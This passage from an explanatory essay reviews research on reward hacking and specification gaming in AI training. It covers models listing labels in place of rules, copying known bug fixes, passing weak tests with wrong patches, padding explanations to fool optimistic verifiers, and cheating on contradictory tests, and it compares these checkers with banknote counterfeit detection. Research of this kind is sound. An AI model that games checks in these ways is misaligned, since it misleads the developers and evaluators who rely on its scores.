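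A list also passes this check. "Train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east" gives the right direction for every train in the question but is useless for any other train.

To expose such lists, the researchers gave every train and car a new name, kept the colors and other attributes the same, and checked the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names matches nothing. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the original check but failed the renamed one. Each model attempted 1,000 tasks, 250 at each of four difficulty levels.

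| Model | Shortcuts in all 1,000 tasks | Hardest 250: solved | Hardest 250: shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 | 44% | 59 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 23% | 18 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 3% | 184 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 2% | 7 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0 | 2% | 0 |

On the hardest tasks, the original check would have accepted about 77 percent of GPT-5 nano's answers and about 50 percent of GPT-5's, so it would have ranked the much weaker model first. Some shortcuts were also hard to spot by eye. In one case, GPT-5 wrote what looked like a proper rule, but its condition was a list of particular cars.

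Helff and colleagues conclude that the behavior is specific to models trained with RLVR, where the rewards come from automated checks. None of the eight models they classed as trained without RLVR produced a shortcut. The evidence is a little weaker because they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and because two OLMo-3 models trained with RLVR also produced no shortcuts. OLMo-3.1, which had the same training for longer, produced 13 shortcuts.

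In a more direct experiment, they trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the train tasks, one with the original check as its reward and one with the renamed check. In the first run, the two checks gave similar scores until about step 250. After that, the original check's score kept rising while the renamed check's score leveled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of a maximum of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment used one small model and one kind of puzzle, but the two runs differed only in the checker.

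Renaming was an easy repair because the whole task was written in symbols that a program could swap. It also depended on someone working out how a list resembled a rule and what the list lacked.

### Answers that the model looked up

SWE-bench and similar benchmarks use real bugs that people have already fixed, so the fix is often on the internet. Passing the tests therefore doesn't show whether the model worked out the patch or copied it.

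In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study for the coding tool company Cursor, Jain measured how often this happened. An AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, and judged that 63 percent of the successful ones had retrieved the known fix. When Cursor removed the project's history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7 to 54.0 percent.

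If 63 percent of Opus's successes were copies, copying accounted for about 55 of its 87 points. Blocking copying lowered the score by only 14 points, so the model could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks without it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a similar result for another leading model, which had copied reference solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved. The model still solved 237 of these when it could not reach the code-hosting site GitHub.

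Whether a copied fix is an accepted error depends on the target property. The copy is enough for someone who wants the bug gone, but it doesn't show whether the model can fix a new bug. A developer who rewards copies in training may be teaching the model to search for existing patches.

### How many tasks accept a wrong patch?

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) estimates how common weak tests are in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that human developers screened. The first version, from June 2026, reported that 28.6 percent of sampled tasks accepted an incorrect patch, but Rajan corrected this to 22.4 percent in November. Other papers have quoted figures close to the original figure.

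Rajan gave an AI attacker, Claude Sonnet 4, the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the real fix, and asked for patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. The attacker produced passing patches on 14 of 49 tasks. On three of those 14, however, the only patches that passed were the real fix, so passing them was correct. Rajan found this by comparing each patch with the real fix, first as text and then by running both on extra inputs.

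The corrected figure still depends heavily on who attacks and what counts as wrong.

| Attacker | Tasks that accept a patch that behaves differently from the real fix | Tasks where the difference shows up on a case in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (average of three runs) | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the real fix (average of three runs) | 32.0% | 10.2% |

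The right-hand column is stricter, because a patch that differs from the real fix somewhere else may be a legitimate alternative. The tests are the same in every row, but the rate ranges from 8 to 58 percent. Rajan therefore recommends that anyone reporting such a rate name the attacker. The sample came from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects.

Weak tests seem to inflate published scores only modestly. In results from 134 public submissions, Rajan found that models' pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of the same rated difficulty. But the gap was nearly the same, 27.1 points, when Rajan flagged every task the attacker passed, including those it passed with a correct patch. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from those tasks being easier to pass. Pooling three attacks left some evidence of a further effect, which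 Rajan calls real but modest.

### From weak tests to bad training

An acceptance figure like Rajan's shows that the checker makes mistakes and that a determined attacker can exploit some of them. But a model in training isn't asked to cheat and isn't shown part of the real fix. The figure also doesn't measure whether wrong patches are easier to write than right ones, or whether a trick that works on one task also works on others.

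Rajan also checked data that developers had already used for training. SWE-smith, a project that generates bug-fixing tasks, released 5,016 attempts that its team had used to train a coding model. The team had kept each attempt because its patch passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of the patches that were not identical to the reference fix, and 19.4 percent gave a different result from the reference on a case that the bug report described. An AI reviewer judged most of those differences harmless but judged 6.9 percent of the 873 patches to be wrong. A second reviewer, a different model, agreed on nearly all of these and marked others as wrong, which puts the share of wrong patches between 6.4 and 10.5 percent. One wrong patch loaded only 400 of the 589 components it should have. Another removed the security checks from a sign-in service.

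The same method gave 5.4 percent for a second public training set, R2E-Gym, and 2.3 percent for a sample from a third, NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces. No person labeled these cases, but the results suggest that the hacked share in such data is a few percent, far below the share of tasks that would accept a deliberately wrong patch.

Weak tests barely hurt performance in Zhang's experiment, but an audit before training predicted where errors would be rewarded. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the weak tests but failed the larger set. Tasks with higher counts tended to have more rewarded errors during training (the rank correlation was 0.80). Errors made up 45.9 percent of rewarded programs on the tasks flagged by the audit and 2.1 percent on the rest. The share of errors didn't grow even when Zhang trained two other models for twice as long,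 although for one of them the experiment could easily have missed a small rise. An audit can therefore identify which tests to repair, but it doesn't measure how much harm they would do.

Unlike the accidental bugs in Zhang's runs, deliberate tricks can be hard to produce through training, even for people who want to produce them. *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of about 750 coding problems that EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, built to watch gaming emerge. The collection has 26 kinds of exploit, each with a verifier that wrongly accepts it, and one secure verifier that should accept only correct programs. Gaming shows up as a gap between the rewards from the exploitable and secure verifiers.

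The researchers trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters against the exploitable verifiers, and the gap grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. Much of the gap came from genuine but buggy attempts that passed because the tests weren't thorough. The models learned to game the verifiers quickly only when prompted to look for exploits.

The group then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploits and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35 percent of the new ones. When not asked to, GPT-OSS still used an exploit about 25 percent of the time, and Qwen did so less than 5 percent of the time.

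Helff and colleagues found a gap that grew during ordinary training, probably because one shortcut, listing the labels, worked on every task. The EleutherAI exploits varied from problem to problem, and if the model rarely tried an exploit, training had little to reinforce.

### Tests that reject correct work

Adding tests can help catch wrong patches, but new tests can also check for things the task never required. When Rajan had an AI model write extra tests to block the wrong patches, the real fix failed 61.9 percent of the tests that gave a clear result. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a larger effort to strengthen SWE-bench Verified, in which researchers first had to revise or remove new tests on 53 of the 500 tasks because the tests depended on details of the reference patch. The remaining tests then rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before.

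Some test suites are already too strict. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a training set, and found 1,091 whose tests would reject a correct patch. For each of these, an AI agent had written a patch that followed the instructions but failed the tests.

False rejections matter for gaming because, when tests reject the correct patches, an accepted error may be the only answer that earns a reward. Something similar happened in Zhang's runs, but because correct programs were scarce. In 12 to 14 percent of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was an accepted error.

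### How often models game

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared finished models in eight settings, five of which did not involve coding. In one, a sales assistant could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a customer service assistant had to give every customer a link to rate the assistant, and the researchers measured whether it left the link out more often for angry customers. Two coding settings included one test with a wrong expected output, so only a program that violated the instructions could pass.

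Every leading model gamed at least sometimes in most settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. These models are all from 2025, so the ranking is out of date. The researchers' other comparison should stay relevant longer. It used four pairs of open models, each consisting of a model and a version of it that developers had trained to reason with reinforcement learning. The reasoning version gamed more in every pair, by 32 to 170 percent in relative terms. Averaged over the pairs, the rate rose by 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others.

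Part of this increase may come from greater ability, since some of the original models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to game them. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the second models' gaming came from flawed rewards or from learning to reason at length.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with files and tools, where an honest solution was always available. The rate at which models used an exploit ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning from the same base model as DeepSeek-V3. The rate for DeepSeek-V3 was 0.6 percent. The two DeepSeek models differ in all of their training after the base, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

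Far higher figures also circulate. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, collects many of them for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI. They measure quite different things:

- The 63 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 is Jain's, and it is the share of successes on one benchmark that retrieved a known fix.
- The figure of about 80 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and covers attempts to cheat on one programming task. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes it as the extreme end of METR's results, from a version of the task that was hard enough.
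- The 72 percent is Thaman's, and it is the share of exploits in which the model's written reasoning included an explicit justification. It is not a rate of gaming at all.

When METR tested OpenAI's o3 before release, it found that the model tried to game the task in 1 to 2 percent of all attempts, according to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a 2025 forum post.

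### Do more capable models game more?

According to Rogero, the evidence is mixed on whether more capable models exploit checkers more. One argument is that they find more gaps and can exploit gaps that weaker models can't. The other is that they have less reason to exploit them, because they can do the task.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) provide the strongest support for the first argument in *ImpossibleBench*. They altered tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the written instructions, told the models to follow the instructions, and counted every pass as cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, but newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. GPT-5, the best performer, passed 76 percent of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected output was wrong, but only 2.9 percent of similar tasks built from short programming puzzles.

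In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build 30 systems, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature separately but not a second set that used the features together. Nearly every model did almost perfectly on the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on the hidden set. The gap between scores on the two sets also grew with project size. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in lines of code, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

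The two arguments can both be right, as a simple model shows. Let *s* be the chance that a model solves the task honestly, *g* the chance that it tries to game the checker if it can't, and *a* the chance that the attempt works. Then

rate of gaming = (1 − *s*) × *g* × *a*

More capability raises both *s* and *a*, which pull in opposite directions. The next table uses invented values, with *g* fixed at 50 percent.

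| | Solves honestly, *s* | Gaming works, *a* | Rate of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 20% | 10% | 4% |
| Middling model | 50% | 60% | 15% |
| Strong model | 95% | 90% | 2% |
| Strong model, harder task | 30% | 90% | 32% |

Zhong and colleagues made honest success impossible, which sets *s* to zero and leaves *g* × *a*. If models are equally inclined to cheat, the more able ones must have higher cheating rates. The SpecBench gap tends to make less able models look worse, because it also counts honest failure. An agent that builds every feature properly but can't make them work together gets the same gap as one that memorizes the visible tests, and SpecBench runs included both cases.

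The bottom row fits Thaman's finding that models that almost never used exploits on the standard tasks used them more often on harder versions. In the train tasks, too, more than 90 percent of shortcuts came from the harder half.

The inclination to game, *g*, also varies widely between models. Listing labels takes almost no skill, so the share of unsolved tasks on which a model lists them is a rough measure of *g*. On the hardest train tasks, this share was under 1% for GPT-5 and about 76% for the smaller GPT-5 nano. For GPT-5 mini, it rose from zero at low reasoning effort to about 42% at high effort, even though the model also solved far more tasks at high effort. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found somewhat more gaming at high effort than at low effort in every model they tested at both levels, although the effect was weak and varied by setting.

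Even within one company's models, cheating can rise or fall in newer versions. Zhong and colleagues saw less cheating from newer Claude models, but Jain found that blocking access to known fixes lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by less than one point and the newer Opus 4.8's by more than 14. Jain did not see the drop grow like this across GPT models.

Instructions can change a model's inclination to cheat without changing its ability to do so. On puzzles with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5 cheated up to 92 percent of the time when the prompt asked for a correct program and said not to modify the tests. When the prompt told it to stop and report any flawed test, it cheated 1 percent of the time. Given the same strict prompt, o3 still cheated 33 percent of the time.

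## Looking for signs of authenticity and looking for signs of fakery

A checker can look for marks that real items have or for faults that they don't. Van Renesse (1998), a specialist in document security, compared the two approaches in *Verifying versus falsifying banknotes*, a study of actual counterfeits. He concluded that a security feature seldom proves a note genuine, so inspection mainly means finding faults.

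Similarly, the philosopher Karl Popper argues in passages collected as *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (2025) that a failed prediction falsifies a scientific theory, while passing a test only means we have found no reason to discard it yet.

*Positive evidence* is an observation that makes an item more likely to have the target property, such as a watermark in the right place. *Negative evidence* makes it less likely. The strength of either depends on how often the observation occurs with real items compared with fakes. Suppose 99.9 percent of genuine notes have a clear watermark, and 60 percent of fakes have something that a cashier would take for one. Seeing a watermark multiplies the odds that the note is real by 0.999/0.6, or about 1.7. Seeing none multiplies them by 0.001/0.4, which divides them by 400.

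| Fakes with a convincing watermark (invented) | Odds that the note is real, if the watermark is there | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | multiplied by 10 | divided by 900 |
| 60% | multiplied by 1.7 | divided by 400 |
| 95% | multiplied by 1.05 | divided by 50 |

As forgers learn to copy the watermark, its presence soon provides almost no evidence that a note is genuine. In the bottom row, a missing watermark is still strong evidence of forgery, but only 5 percent of fakes lack one, so the cashier has to look for other faults too.

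Counting signs of authenticity is risky because a fake can have several of them. A cashier who gives a point each for the feel of the paper, the watermark and the security thread would accept a $100 note printed on a bleached $5 note, even though the wrong portrait in the watermark is enough to prove that it is fake.

A missing security feature is strong evidence that a banknote is fake because a central bank makes all its notes to one standard. Good answers to a question have no such standard, and even a correct proof may skip a routine step or use unusual notation. A missing feature is therefore weaker evidence that a proof is wrong.

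### Credit without deductions

If a checker gives points for good signs and never deducts any, adding material can raise the score but never lower it. An optimizer will then tend to add every sign it can produce easily, as happened with the rubrics that mostly listed things to include.

A checker that only deducts for faults has the opposite weakness. It would pass a blank page, which contains no false statements. Inspectors reject blank paper as a banknote because they count a missing watermark as a fault. A checker of answers must likewise count missing content as a fault, or the safest answer will be to say nothing.

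An *optimistic* verifier scores answers above their true quality on average, and a *pessimistic* one scores them below it. A checker that only adds credit tends to be optimistic, since nothing offsets the credit it gives for padding. Normally nobody can measure exactly how optimistic a verifier is, because that requires knowing the true quality of every answer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task in which a program can compute the true quality.

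### Reasons that a program can compute

The task uses the kind of access rules that decide whether an AI agent may take an action, such as sending an email. A model reads the rules, a request and the decision, then explains the decision in a few sentences. Each request has ten features, including the user's role, the type of login and whether the message contains passwords. The features can combine in only 124,416 ways, so a program can try them all.

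A set of features is *sufficient* if their values settle the decision whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is a *minimal sufficient reason* if dropping any feature makes it insufficient. For example, if the only rule blocks interns from sending passwords, the minimal sufficient reason for blocking an intern's email is that the sender is an intern and the message contains a password.

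The true score of an explanation combines two measures. *Precision* is the share of the cited features that belong to a minimal reason. *Recall* is the share of a minimal reason that the explanation cites, using whichever reason it covers best. The score is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

with deductions for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. In the example, citing just the two relevant features scores 1. Citing all ten gives a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.2, and a score of 0.33.

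Arunkumar and colleagues made seven versions of this checker, each degraded in one way. Before training a model, they audited the checkers on explanations generated for 60 requests. Some explanations were complete and precise, while others were padded, incomplete or irrelevant. The *selection error* is the chance that a checker gives the higher score to the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half an error.

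They then trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, for 150 steps against each checker. The exact checker also scored every explanation, but its scores did not affect the training. Before this training, the model's true score was 0.731 on 96 requests governed by rules it never trained on.

| Checker | What it does | Selection error | True score after training, by run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Computes the true score | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
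| Outcome only | Checks only that the explanation states the right decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | Checks how far the cited features settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Leaves out precision | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Noise, 5% | Misreads whether each feature is cited 5% of the time | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% | The same, 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% | The same, 30% of the time | 0.308 | 0.641 |
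| Coarse | Cannot tell some related features apart | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Out of date | Uses rules with one missing | 0.023–0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| AI judge | Uses a language model to read which features the explanation cites | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The AI judge's selection error comes from a second audit, which used the training rules.

The outcome-only check did no better than chance, because good and bad explanations both state the right decision. The sufficiency check misranked about one pair in five, because a sufficient set of features remains sufficient when irrelevant ones are added.

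A checker can give very inaccurate scores and still have a low selection error. In one run, the out-of-date checker's average score was 0.458 at the end of training, but the model's true score reached 0.840. Training compares several answers to the same request, so ranking them correctly matters more than scoring them accurately.

### Eight features where three decide

With the exact checker, the model's score improved from 0.731 to 0.871 on average. In the first run with the sufficiency check, the check's reported score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. That fall is fairly small, but the model also missed the improvement it would have made with the exact checker.

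Late in that training, the model explained why the rules had blocked an email from an intern. It cited eight features, among them the intern's role, the missing login and two earlier violations, but only three features decided the matter. Its recall was 1 and its precision was 3/8, or 0.375, so its true score was

2 × 0.375 × 1 / 1.375 = 0.55

The sufficiency check gave it 1.00, the same as it would have given the three features alone.

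Padding is easier than finding the right three features. A model that picked three of the ten features at random would pick the right three once in 120 tries on average. If it picked eight at random, it would include those three 47 percent of the time.

The average number of features cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in this run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations got slightly shorter, so a limit on length would not have caught the padding. The recall-only checker also led to padding and gave a score of 0.974 when the true score was 0.692.

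The outcome-only check failed in another way, because almost every explanation stated the right decision from the start. All the answers to a request therefore earned the same reward, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

The AI judge scored the untrained model's explanations too high, at 0.884 instead of 0.731, so the researchers informally expected the model to exploit it. But the training did no measurable harm. In the second audit, after training, the judge's rankings were mostly right and its scores were slightly pessimistic on average. A checker's optimism therefore depends partly on which answers it scores. The researchers ran the AI judge only once.

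### How much does optimism matter?

Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the results. If *s* is the selection error on the training rules and *u* is the share of steps that changed the model, the loss compared with exact rewards was roughly

loss = β × *s* × *u*

where β was 1.81 for optimistic checkers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. By this measure, an optimistic checker did 2.3 times as much damage for the same amount of misranking.

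But this comparison depends heavily on *u*. On the training rules, the optimistic sufficiency check and the pessimistic checker with 15 percent noise had similar selection errors, 0.209 and 0.192. The true score also ended below the exact runs by similar amounts, 0.20 and 0.23 with the sufficiency check and 0.19 and 0.22 with the noisy checker. The sufficiency check looks worse in the formula because only 55 to 66 percent of its steps changed the model, while every step with the noisy checker did.

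The replication gives better evidence that optimism matters. The researchers rewrote the training program in different software and ran eight more configurations with two models. In one configuration, which they ran twice, the sufficiency check lowered the true score by 0.083 and 0.093 points, while 15 percent noise lowered it by only 0.018 and 0.012. The recall-only checker lowered it by 0.122. Fitting the formula to the new runs alone, they estimated that optimistic checkers were 3.2 times as damaging, although the 95 percent interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5.

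The sufficiency check lowered the true score in all ten comparisons in the new software, by more than two standard errors in seven, and led to more citations in all ten. But the size of the loss did not replicate. It ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. Arunkumar and colleagues found that neither the size of the trained add-on nor the numerical precision of the weights explained the difference. Of the predictions they recorded before the replication runs, nine held, six failed and one held only within the margin of error.

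In one pair of runs, Phi-3.5-mini lost more from the sufficiency check when it was already better at the task. It lost almost nothing after a short initial training and 0.087 after a longer one. A model may need some skill before it can exploit a checker.

The researchers also tried 14 public access policies. The audit gave similar results, but the task was too easy for training to change much, so they could not measure any damage. On five of these policies, the model that had learned to pad cited nearly every feature. It still got the highest overall score of the six models compared, 0.779, though the differences were within the margin of error. A score that averages precision and recall can hide padding.

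### Are noisy verifiers good enough?

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on short Python tasks and reversed some of the test results at random. The model scored within 1 point of one trained on clean results when 20 percent were reversed, about 2 points below it at 30 percent, and much lower at 40 percent. They evaluated the models on only 90 problems, and the margin of error at 20 percent allows for a loss of up to 2.9 points.

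Their main experiments used an unusually mild kind of noise, in which each reversal affected all the model's answers to a question at once. The reward then pushes the model in exactly the wrong direction with probability *p* and in the right direction otherwise. On average, the push is 1 − 2*p* times its normal size, which is still 60 percent at *p* = 0.2. When the researchers instead reversed the results of individual answers at a rate of 10 percent, the model's best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for reversing whole groups and 0.900 for clean results.

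Plesner and colleagues also drew new random errors each time the model saw a question, so it could not learn to trigger a particular one. They say that these controlled experiments don't represent persistent blind spots. Their experiment with AI judges probably included such blind spots. When they replaced the tests with a 4-billion-parameter judge, its scores rose while the model's performance on real tests peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652. A 30-billion-parameter judge did much better, with a peak of 0.871. These were single runs.

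The noise levels in the two studies aren't comparable either. Arunkumar and colleagues applied noise to each of ten features separately. At 15 percent noise, the chance of misreading at least one feature is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80 percent, so most explanations got a corrupted score.

In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduced random errors on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and found false rejections more harmful than false acceptances, according to Arunkumar and colleagues. Rad and colleagues found the reverse on Python tasks. *Checking the Checkers* reports that their model scored 20.8 with clean rewards. When *J*, the gap between the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers, was 0.3, it scored 16.0 with mostly false rejections and 14.6 with mostly false acceptances.

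Task difficulty might explain the disagreement. In Rad and colleagues' equation, the speed of learning is proportional to *J*/σ, where σ is the spread of the rewards. Two checkers can both have a *J* of 0.3 even if one rejects 70 percent of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, while the other accepts every correct answer and 70 percent of wrong ones.

| Share of answers that are correct | *J*/σ with false rejections | *J*/σ with false acceptances |
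|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| 90% | 0.7 | 1.8 |

False acceptances slow learning more when most answers are wrong, because there are more wrong answers to accept, and false rejections slow it more when most are right. Both results could therefore be correct, since GSM8K is easy for many models, while Rad and colleagues' model solved only about a fifth of its tasks even after clean training. This explanation is a conjecture from the equation, and it assumes that training compares many answers at once. With only a few, the difference shrinks, because a very strict checker often rejects all of them.

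Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately, but their method could not show which error is worse. Suppose the false rejection rate is 30 percent and the false acceptance rate is 10 percent, and each kind of error affects either the whole group of answers or none of it. The ranking of the answers is unchanged 63 percent of the time, reversed 3 percent of the time, and lost the other 34 percent of the time because every answer gets the same reward. Swapping the two rates gives the same figures.

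All these experiments with random errors leave out the main danger of false acceptances, which is that a model can learn to trigger them, whereas it gains nothing from having correct answers rejected. *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, concludes that this danger matters more than how often errors occur.

### The cost of strictness

Arunkumar and colleagues recommend erring toward pessimism when a designer has to choose. The cost is that a strict checker rejects good work.

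In *Does banknote quality affect counterfeit detection?*, Van der Horst, Eschelbach and colleagues (2016) measured this by asking 250 consumers and 261 cashiers in Germany and the Netherlands to sort 200 euro notes by hand, 20 of them fake. Cashiers caught 88 percent of the fakes and wrongly rejected 4.8 percent of the genuine notes, while consumers caught 79 percent and wrongly rejected 8.3 percent. Genuine notes that looked brand new were rejected most often, at 14.7 percent.

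Some participants got a cleaner set of notes. Cashiers with clean sets caught about one more fake out of 20, but clean sets also raised the rate of wrong rejections by an average of 1.5 percentage points. The participants became stricter without getting any better at telling real notes from fakes. By contrast, people who reported checking more security features caught more fakes.

Retailers receive an average of about 120 notes a day, so a shop that wrongly rejected 4.8 percent of them would turn away about six good notes daily. If fakes were as rare as Judson estimates for US currency, about one in 80,000, the shop would see one fake roughly every two years. Real cashiers are surely less suspicious than people who know they are being tested, which seems reasonable given these figures.

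Strict checkers used in AI training reject some correct answers. *TinyV* (2025) used a language model to find correct answers that a mathematics checker had rejected. *Checking the Checkers* reports that 38.5 percent of 226,000 rejected answers were correct, and that the most common reasons were differences in language, formatting or notation. For example, a simple checker can reject 1/e² − 1/6 when the stored answer is the equivalent (6 − e²)/(6e²). Correcting the false rejections raised the trained model's score from 51.82 to 54.46.

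False rejections also leave the model with fewer questions it can learn from, since it learns nothing when every answer to a question gets the same reward. Suppose a model answers a question eight times and has a 20 percent chance of being right each time. The chance that all eight answers are marked wrong is 17 percent with a perfect checker and 36 percent with one that rejects 40 percent of correct answers.

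A verifier can reject correct responses most often on the problems from which the model has most to learn. *Checking the Checkers* cites a verifier that had no stored answers and rejected 49.0 percent of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6 percent for the easiest quarter.

People can have a banknote examined if someone wrongly rejects it. De Nederlandsche Bank's *Counterfeit banknotes* tells the Dutch public to hand in suspicious notes for examination, and the bank pays out the value of any that are genuine. But when a checker rejects a correct answer in training, the answer usually is not examined again, and if other answers to the same question pass, the next update makes the model less likely to give the correct one.

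## Open checks and secret checks

Designers can also try to protect a checker by hiding which features it looks for. A check is *overt* if the people or programs being checked know these features, and *covert* if the designer keeps the features from them. Secrecy prevents them from deliberately copying the features, but an optimizer can still game a covert check if it can see which items pass.

### Three levels of banknote features

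Central banks use both open and secret checks. The usual way of grading banknote features comes from the European Central Bank (ECB), according to Reconnaissance's trade glossary entry *Level 1, 2, 3 and 4 security features*. *Banknote design for retailers and public* (De Heij, 2010) lists how many features the ECB wanted at each of the first three levels in its second series of euro notes.

| Level | Who checks | How | Features wanted |
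|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | By sight and touch, without tools | 6 |
| 2 | Shops and cash-handling companies | With ultraviolet lamps, detectors and sorting machines | 2 for people, at least 4 for machines |
| 3 | The central bank | With sensors in its own sorting machines | 4 to 6 |

A fourth level covers forensic examination.

Public features work anywhere and can stop a fake before it changes hands. Level 2 features help cashiers, who according to de Heij need to check a note in under two seconds without starting an argument with the customer. The central bank's secret features, often rare chemicals, usually catch a fake only after somebody has lost money on it. But they let the bank take it out of circulation, and they still work even if forgers learn to copy everything else.

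Features tend to move down these levels as they age. De Heij's example is ink that glows under ultraviolet light, which central banks introduced in the 1970s for their own machines. Dutch shops began using ultraviolet lamps around 1985. By 2010, forgers were targeting shops with fakes whose ultraviolet features looked as good as the real ones or better. A feature can't stay secret once shops can check it with a lamp, because forgers can buy the same lamp and test their fakes at home.

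Central bank sensors are harder for a forger to learn from, because a note reaches them after it has been spent and nobody tells the forger whether it passed.

### From secrecy to publicity

Until the 1970s, central banks told the public very little about how to recognize a real banknote, because they thought explaining the features would mainly help forgers. According to an article for CashEssentials, a website about cash, the Bank of Finland printed its first brochure on security features in 1981 and intended it only for bank cashiers. The article's author, who was helping to plan the country's next notes, had great difficulty getting a copy. When those notes came out in 1986 and 1987, the bank sent every household in Finland a brochure about their watermark, thread and raised printing.

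Central banks changed their minds when photocopiers, and later color copiers, created many more potential forgers. More people then had to be able to recognize a fake.

Some central banks published leaflets describing more than 20 security features, more than most people could remember. Austria chose five, one for each finger. The Bank of England now tells people that they can verify any of its notes by checking just two features.

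Advertising only a few features also lets a central bank keep others in reserve. CashEssentials calls these *sleeping features*. Forgers will probably concentrate on the advertised features. If they learn to copy those, the bank can announce another, which makes fakes without it easier to spot, including those already printed. De Heij suggests a bank might advertise three public features and keep two in reserve.

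A sleeping feature is only partly secret, because it is on every note for anyone to see, but the forger doesn't know whether people will ever look for it. A careful forger may copy it anyway, and the bank can announce it only once. It also costs money, whether or not anyone ever checks it. De Heij estimates that a €50 note costs about 7 cents to make, so if it had 20 features, each would cost about a third of a cent per note on average.

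### Fakes that say they are fake

Making checks public helps only if people carry them out. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, identified 67,963 fake euro notes in 2025, according to its *Loss arising from counterfeits falls significantly*. Some had "MovieMoney" or "Prop copy" printed on them and imitated none of the security features. Forgers had mostly made €10 and €20 notes this way, but more were now making €50s. The Bundesbank's *Fewer counterfeits in circulation* adds that the share of simple fakes rose slightly in the first half of 2026. Some of the newer ones are marked "facsimile" or "Geçersiz", Turkish for "invalid".

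According to the Bundesbank's *Counterfeit euro banknote*, forgers covered the "MovieMoney" label on some notes with an imitation signature. They apparently thought the label was the part most likely to give the notes away, and didn't add a watermark.

The quality of these notes is not unusual. The ECB's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026) reports 444,000 fakes withdrawn in 2025, or 14 per million genuine notes in circulation, one of the lowest rates since the euro began. Most of the fakes had no security features or only very poor imitations.

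Few people know the features well. Anderson and Williams mention surveys in which many people could not name any. Mitchell, in *Banknote Security*, reports that 75 percent of people in a Dutch survey knew that euro notes have a watermark, but only 5 percent knew what it shows.

People can still recognize many fakes when they try. In two experiments, van der Horst, Snell and Theeuwes (2020), in *Finding counterfeited banknotes*, used 20 real counterfeits, each of which had already fooled at least one person, and 40 genuine notes. In the first experiment, 63 members of the public judged pictures of the notes on a screen. In the second, 30 others handled the notes, half of them wearing a sleep mask. The researchers measured performance by

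*d*′ = *z*(share of fakes caught) − *z*(share of genuine notes rejected)

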